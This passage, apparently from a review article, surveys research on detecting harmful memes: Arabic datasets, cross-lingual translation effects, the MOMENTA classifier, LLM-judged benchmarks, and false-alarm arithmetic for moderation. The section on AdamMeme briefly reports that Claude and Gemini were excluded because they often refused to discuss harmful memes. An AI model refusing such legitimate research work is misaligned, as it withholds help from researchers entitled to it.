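Sharing the labelled memes is also difficult. Gasparini and colleagues keep their dataset behind a password and require users to accept a copyright notice. Kmainasi and colleagues release the text, labels and references to the images, partly to protect privacy. If those references are links, the dataset will shrink as people delete posts.

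Access has not become noticeably easier since 2022, and researchers still cannot collect memes from private groups. This matters especially for studying harmful memes, because people may share things in a closed group that they would not post publicly.

### Arabic memes

Firoj Alam's later work has mostly addressed another gap, the shortage of data in languages other than English. In 2024, Alam and colleagues released ArMeme, a dataset of Arabic memes annotated for propaganda. Zaghouani and colleagues report that the team collected about 129,000 memes and annotated about 6,000; Kmainasi and colleagues give the final size as 5,725. Alam and others then used several language models to help add hate labels to about 3,000 memes from this line of work. In *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) count 398 hateful memes among 3,061, or 13%. SemEval-2024 Task 4,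 a contest on persuasion in memes, was also part of the effort to move beyond English.

AHA-Memes followed in July 2026, with Alam as last author. Kmainasi and colleagues collected memes from Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and X. Because hateful memes are rare, they used Gemma-3-12B, a vision-language model, to provisionally label 71,000 memes, then used these labels to choose 5,000 for people to annotate. Of those, 1,850 (37%) were hateful. This method avoids relying only on search terms, but it could introduce a new bias, because annotators may see too little subtle hate if the model fails to detect it.

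Three native Arabic speakers labelled the memes, using guidelines in Arabic and English. They did not count a crude insult as hateful unless it attacked a protected group. Hateful memes can have several more labels, including mocking, incitement, dehumanization and slurs. Harmless memes can be labelled for humour and sarcasm.

Alam, Biswas and colleagues then used the dataset in a contest, which they describe in *ARGUARD SHARED TASK* (2026). Thirty-five teams took part in the contest's final phase, some working on memes and others on harmful requests to chatbots. The table gives the annotators' agreement and the best macro-F1 scores for memes.

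| Task | Agreement (kappa) | Best score, AHA-Memes paper | Best score, ArGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful or not | 0.91 | 0.768 | 0.823 |
| Detailed labels | 0.75 for types of attack, 0.67 for harmless types | 0.340 | 0.419 |

The last two columns come from different test sets, of 1,000 and 500 memes, so the gap between them is not a reliable measure of progress. The winner of the first ArGuard task combined 22 models, 18 of which used both the picture and the text.

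The kappa of 0.91 is much higher than HarMeme's 0.695. The narrower question and several rounds of training probably helped. But the three annotators worked for one company under one set of rules, so the score doesn't measure how far Arabic speakers in general would agree.

Small samples are still a problem for the detailed labels, even in a dataset of this size. Only 17 memes call for excluding a group, and three of them are in the test set. Macro-F1 gives each of the ten detailed labels equal weight, so those three memes determine a tenth of the score. The training labels may also be less complete than the test labels. In the training set, 9.9% of memes have more than one detailed label, compared with 21.4% in the test set. Kmainasi and colleagues attribute this difference to a subset that three people labelled.

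They also release about 66,000 more memes labelled by Gemini 3.1 Pro. This makes unlabelled Arabic memes much less scarce, but nobody has checked Gemini's labels by hand, and the team uses only the 5,000 human-labelled memes for its main results.

### Memes that cross languages and cultures

Users often reuse a familiar meme's picture with new words. Sharma and colleagues give the example of "Distracted Boyfriend", a stock photograph of a man looking at another woman, used both for harmless jokes and to mock women. Some users change the picture instead, as when the Proud Boys, a violent far-right group, dressed the cartoon character Pepe the Frog in their uniform.

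Repackaging complicates the routine step of removing duplicates. Kmainasi and colleagues treated two memes as near-duplicates if an image encoder gave them similar lists of numbers, and kept only one. That could remove a harmful meme because its picture is almost the same as a harmless one's. Kiela and colleagues put great effort into creating such pairs.

Memes also spread between languages. The survey describes Shifman's study of a joke about computers and romance, which adapted well to most of nine languages but not to Arabic, perhaps because it was culturally inappropriate. It also cites research on far-right memes, most of which came from English-speaking organizations or relied on English-language references.

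Wang and colleagues found that vision-language models labelled memes best when given the original captions. To test whether a platform could translate everything into English instead, they took six existing datasets, in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. They translated the captions with Google Translate and left the pictures unchanged.

For example, the caption of one Arabic meme translates literally as "You made me hate girls." In Arabic it is a harmless, exaggerated complaint from a lovers' quarrel, but the English version looks like hatred of women.

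Wang and colleagues also recommend writing the instructions to the model in the meme's own language, though their results support this only weakly. When the models received no examples, instructions in the meme's language raised the average score for two of six models and lowered it for four. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 0.663 to 0.671, while GPT-4o mini fell from 0.621 to 0.553.

Background knowledge seems to matter more. For *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, English and Hindi. Annotators wrote three explanations of the joke in each meme and a short note on its cultural context. Thirteen vision-language models then generated two explanations of each meme, one from the picture alone and one from the picture and the note.

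The note helped all thirteen models, raising their average score from 44.6 to 56.4 on a scale where 100 means that an explanation closely matches the human ones. Weaker models gained most, with InternVL3.5-2B improving by 24 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by only 1.5. Part of the gain could come from models repeating words in the note, since the same group of annotators wrote the notes and the human explanations. But human raters also preferred the explanations written with a note, for all nine models they judged.

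Dipto and colleagues left out hateful and political memes, so their experiment doesn't show that context would improve the detection of harm. It also relied on people to write the notes, and no platform could have people do that for every post.

Software may be able to find some of that context itself. In *MemeBench*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on 1,253 Chinese and English memes, and every model described the picture more reliably than it supplied the background. For four of the models, they added a search that first identified the characters or people in the meme and then looked them up on the web. The share of complete explanations rose by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points, but the models left out more of what was visible in the picture.

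## Building and testing a classifier

The systems in the survey range from simple text classifiers to ensembles of several large networks. MOMENTA, which five of the survey's authors helped build, has most of the parts that recur in the others.

### How MOMENTA works

MOMENTA uses features of the whole meme and of its details. Pramanick and colleagues call the whole-meme features global. These are lists of numbers that represent the picture and the words, and they come from CLIP, a pair of encoders pretrained on 400 million images with their accompanying text.

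For the local features, Google tools find faces and objects in the picture and suggest related topics, such as "Joe Biden" or "US election". An image encoder turns each face or object into 4,096 numbers, and a text encoder turns each topic into 768. For the sloth meme about the night nurses, the topics might include "sleep", the part of the joke missing from the caption.

The system weights the faces and objects by relevance and joins them to the global image list, then does the same with the topics and the global text list. Cross-modal attention computes one share for the image and one for the text, which add up to 1, and multiplies each list by 1 plus its share. For example, shares of 0.7 and 0.3 give factors of 1.7 and 1.3. Each factor is at least 1, so neither list can drop out. The network then merges the lists and produces two outputs, one for harm and one for the target. During training,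 mistakes about the target count only if the meme is harmful.

Pramanick and colleagues also tested simpler versions. These are the scores for sorting HarMeme's COVID-19 memes into harmful and harmless:

| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best image-only network | 69.8% | 0.637 |
| Text-only network | 70.2% | 0.663 |
| CLIP alone | 74.2% | 0.739 |
| CLIP with topics | 78.1% | 0.776 |
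| MOMENTA without cross-modal attention | 80.8% | 0.802 |
| Best competitor (VisualBERT) | 81.4% | 0.801 |
| MOMENTA | 83.8% | 0.828 |

Adding the topics to CLIP raises accuracy by almost four points, and adding cross-modal attention to the nearly complete system raises it by three. MOMENTA has a smaller lead over VisualBERT, correctly classifying about nine more of the 354 test memes.

Three linguists who labelled the same test set reached 90.7% accuracy. Pramanick and colleagues report the linguists' macro-F1 as 0.836, which would put MOMENTA almost level with people, but the two human figures are inconsistent. An accuracy of 90.7% means 33 mistakes, and with 33 mistakes on this test set, macro-F1 can't be lower than about 0.89.

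One very harmful meme that MOMENTA missed had no harmful words or gestures, and its topics ("palace", "summer" and "mansion") did not help.

### Reading the survey's results table

In the survey's results table, the number of labels matters at least as much as the type of harm. MOMENTA has an F1 of 0.83 on the COVID-19 memes with two labels, but only 0.55 on the same memes when it must separate very harmful from partially harmful ones. The test set also has only 21 very harmful memes, which determine a third of the three-level score. The table therefore supports a narrower claim than Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that detection works comparatively well for harmful and hateful memes and less well for the rest.

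The results for hate vary just as widely. A CLIP-based classifier has an F1 of 0.56 on Facebook's Hateful Memes, while another system has AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.97 for identifying the protected category and the type of attack. F1 and AUROC are different metrics, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure progress. Scores also depend on the data. The same antisemitism detector scored 0.90 on posts from Gab and 0.71 on posts from Twitter.

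Outside the harm and hate categories, one cyberbullying study reaches 0.87, apparently in accuracy. That is higher than most of the hate results, but the study is not really about memes. The Tamil troll-meme study under the same heading has F1 scores of 0.47 to 0.52, which Sharma and colleagues rightly call close to random. The propaganda scores of 0.48 to 0.59 are similar but reflect better performance, because those systems choose among many techniques and guessing would normally score far lower.

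The survey's text and table label two results for offensive memes differently. The text reports an F1 of 0.71 for one study and an accuracy of 0.50 for another, but the table lists the 0.71 as accuracy and the 0.50 as F1. On a two-way choice, an accuracy of 0.50 is no better than random guessing, while an F1 of 0.50 could be better or worse than guessing, depending on how many of the memes are offensive. Citing either number requires checking the original studies.

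### Veiled meanings

People can hide an attack in a meme by using irony or a code, such as the triple parentheses that antisemites put around names. Sharma and colleagues list this kind of abstraction first among the challenges in their survey.

In *AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o sorts memes by type of harm, prompts the model under test to explain the harm in each one, and scores the answer from 1 to 10. A score below 4 counts as a failure. GPT-4o then rewrites the caption to make the harm less obvious, keeps the picture, and tests the model again.

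Among 11 models, failure rates ranged from 2.2% for GPT-4o to 54.1% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Rewriting the captions raised every model's average failure rate by less than five percentage points. In one case, GPT-4o explained a crude meme about abusing a goat but missed the same idea when the new caption only hinted at it. GPT-4o's low failure rate is suspect because it also ran the test. Claude and Gemini were left out because they often refused to discuss the memes.

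In *MemeArena* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the same group tried to reduce the bias by using four judges from different developers. Fifteen models explained each meme as three imagined people might see it, ranging from someone close to its subject to someone who came across it by chance. The judges merged the explanations into a shared guideline and used it to compare the models in pairs.

Gemini 2 won 89.7% of its comparisons. GPT-4o came sixth, behind the smaller GPT-4o mini, and Qwen-VL-Max came fourth although it had failed on 38.6% of the memes in AdamMeme. The two tests rank the models so differently that neither is a safe guide to which one understands memes best. All four judges were also among the models being compared, though they never judged their own answers while writing the guideline. Both tests use only memes already judged harmful, so a model is not penalized for calling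 every meme harmful.

### Missing context and weak visual features

Sharma and colleagues hoped that richer metadata would supply missing context, but they offer little evidence for this. They cite an offensive-meme detector whose accuracy rose by one point when common-sense knowledge was added, and they take this as a sign that such knowledge is important. MOMENTA's topics helped more, and in Wang and colleagues' MemeBench tests, a web search made the models' explanations more complete. But these additions describe the picture's subject, not who posted the meme or why, and MOMENTA's input doesn't include that information.

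The survey also reports that visual features do little to separate harmful memes from harmless ones. Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), from Firoj Alam's group, have since compared images and text directly by training several image-only and text-only classifiers in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*. Both kinds did badly on Hateful Memes, with average macro-F1 scores of 0.47 for images and 0.51 for text, as expected from a dataset designed so that neither alone is enough. On the Arabic propaganda memes of ArMeme, the averages were 0.27 for images and 0.48 for text.

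Text may carry more of the meaning. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) collected 9,895 memes and recorded the smallest change that would reverse each label. (Akshit Sharma is not the Shivam Sharma who led the survey.) The deciding cue was in the text in 76% of the memes, in the image in 19%, and in both in 5%. GPT-5.5 proposed these cues, and the researchers kept only memes for which other models confirmed the result with high confidence. That filter could have removed many memes whose harm depends on image and text together, so 5% is probably too low.

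### New memes without new labels

Harmful memes change with the news, and collecting labels can take months. Sharma and colleagues hope few-shot learning will help, because it lets a system learn to recognize a new kind of meme or apply a new policy from a handful of examples.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether few-shot methods can match trained ones. Lang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Shallow Humor to Metaphor*, gave GPT-4o 50 labelled examples and compared it with seven fully trained systems. On MAMI's misogynistic memes, GPT-4o scored 80.8% and the best trained system scored 75.3%. GPT-4o did worse than the best trained system on Hateful Memes, with 66.6% against 75.6%, and on ToxiCN, a Chinese dataset, where it scored 71.3% and MOMENTA scored 77.9%. Lang and colleagues write that few-shot methods consistently fall short of trained ones, but their MAMI results contradict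 this.

Their own system, ALARM, needs no human labels at all:

1. A vision-language model labels a large set of memes, and ALARM keeps the fifth about which the model is most confident.
2. ALARM pairs each supposedly harmful meme with the most similar supposedly harmless one, and the reverse.
3. The model describes what makes the two memes in each pair different.
4. From these descriptions it builds a list of at most 15 rules, adding, editing and dropping rules as it goes.
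5. The model uses the rules to judge the harder memes.

One rule is to watch for text or images that associate a group with negative traits. With this rule, the model identified an attack in a plain silhouette with a caption about changing every country it touches.

ALARM's best scores were 75.8% on Hateful Memes, 85.5% on MAMI and 79.2% on ToxiCN. All three beat the trained systems in the comparison, though on Hateful Memes the margin was a single meme out of 500. Lang and colleagues also tested adaptation by moving systems between Hateful Memes and MAMI. ALARM did best, but it could draw its rules from the unlabelled test memes, while the competing systems had only examples from the other dataset. This is a fair test of a change of topic, but it doesn't test performance on memes that appeared after the model's training.

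A system that learns from its own labels can also reinforce its mistakes. Kmainasi and colleagues trained a model further on unlabelled memes, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On ArMeme, its macro-F1 rose from 0.597 to 0.612. On Hateful Memes, the model began to favour the more common label, and the share of hateful memes it detected fell from 72.9% to 64.4%. ALARM doesn't retrain its model, but an error the model makes confidently could still become a rule.

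### Trained classifiers against general models

In 2026, Sharma and Patil tested whether general vision-language models make specialized classifiers unnecessary. They compared four leading models with their own system, MemePIVOT, on HarMeme's 354 test memes. MemePIVOT matches individual words to patches of the picture, ignores words and patches without a good match, and combines the result with CLIP's representation of the whole meme. They trained it on HarMeme but tested the general models zero-shot, allowing them to answer only 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless.

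| System | Accuracy | Harmful memes caught (of 124) | False alarms (of 230) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | 88.0% | about 109 | about 27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 92 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% | 39 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.4% | 31 | 19 |
| Label everything harmless | 65.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 61.8% | about 24 | about 35 |

The last two columns are calculated from the published scores. When a model outputs only 0 or 1, its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of harmless memes it correctly labels harmless, so accuracy and AUROC together determine the counts. For MemePIVOT, the columns are calculated from accuracy and F1.

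GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the do-nothing strategy by only 16 and 12 memes, and Kimi K2.6 fell below it. Their main error was missing memes that the annotators had labeled harmful. Longer reasoning didn't obviously help, since Claude produced about 34 tokens (pieces of words) per meme and Kimi about 845.

These scores don't show that the models can't understand harmful memes. Of the 124 harmful memes, 103 are only "partially harmful", and HarMeme's guidelines include political satire. A model that lets a mild joke about a politician pass is marked wrong, though many moderators would agree with it. MemePIVOT learned from thousands of examples what HarMeme's annotators counted as harmful, while the general models had one short prompt. The developers of all four have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them.

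Training a classifier helps less when it is then used on different data. Sharma and Patil trained another copy of MemePIVOT on PrideMM, where it scored 76.9%, and tested it on Hateful Memes. Accuracy fell to 61.1% and AUROC to 0.63, even though both datasets label hate. Three competing systems did worse. Kmainasi and colleagues report 74.1% on Hateful Memes for GPT-4.1 without training it on that dataset's labels, although the two test sets may differ and the model could have seen this widely used dataset before. A platform with its own rules and plenty of labelled memes has good reason to train a classifier, but one that faces an unfamiliar topic may do better with a general model.

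MemePIVOT's F1 of 0.837 also can't be compared directly with MOMENTA's 0.828. MOMENTA's figure is a macro-F1, while MemePIVOT's must be for the harmful class alone, because 88% accuracy on this test set implies a macro-F1 of at least 0.85. The survey's problem with mixed versions of F1 persists four years later.

### Labels with explanations

A moderator can check a flag more easily if it comes with a reason. Kmainasi and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model to label memes and explain its labels. They first trained it on labels, explanations and reasoning steps, most of them written by larger models. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produced 16 answers for each meme and received a reward for a correct label, the right format and an explanation close to the reference.

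On ArMeme, the model's reasoning got shorter while its reward kept rising, so the researchers added a reward for reaching a minimum length. The finished model scored 82.0% on Hateful Memes, against 79.9% for the group's earlier system. On ArMeme, the best macro-F1 rose from 0.536 to 0.612, but a plain classifier without explanations had higher accuracy (76.6% against 72.8%).

The explanation scores measure similarity to a reference text, so they would not reveal whether a convincing explanation had nothing to do with how the model reached the label.

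Alam's group has also tried to avoid relying on any single dataset. In *MemeLens*, Shahroor, Kmainasi and colleagues (2026) present a shared model for many meme tasks. According to QCRI's description of *MemeLens-VLM*, the model was trained on 38 public datasets covering 20 tasks and nine languages, and gives a label before an explanation. Pooling the datasets should make the model less dependent on one team's idea of harm, but it also mixes conflicting definitions, and a platform would still have to choose one.

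### What a flag is worth

All these test sets contain a far larger share of harmful memes than an ordinary feed probably does, so most flags in a real feed would be wrong. If 1% of memes are harmful, and a classifier flags 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones, only about 4% of its flags are correct.

Current systems would do only slightly better. The explaining model catches 72.9% of hateful memes and lets through 87.5% of the others, so about 5.6% of its flags would be right. Its self-trained version has a lower macro-F1 but raises fewer false alarms, so 7.7% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, a classifier that catches 80% of hateful memes would have to let through about 99.2% of the others.

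Automatically removing every flagged post would mostly delete harmless ones. The flags could still help moderators, who would find 80% of the harmful memes by checking a fifth of the feed. Cost also matters at this scale, because the general models in Sharma and Patil's test used between 271 and 1,384 tokens per meme, so a million memes would take at least 271 million tokens.

Sharma and colleagues also propose counter-memes, which answer a harmful meme with another joke instead of removing it. To support this, they cite work on memes that raise awareness of racism and on women who use humour to push back against sexism online, and they argue that people shouldn't leave humour to the far right. However, the survey reports no experiment on whether counter-memes change anyone's mind or slow the spread of the original meme.

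False alarms are a problem for counter-memes too. If software posted a counter-meme under every meme that the 80% classifier flagged, about 24 out of 25 would appear under harmless memes. Because a counter-meme often reuses the picture or names from the original, a classifier that associates those with harm could also flag the counter-meme.
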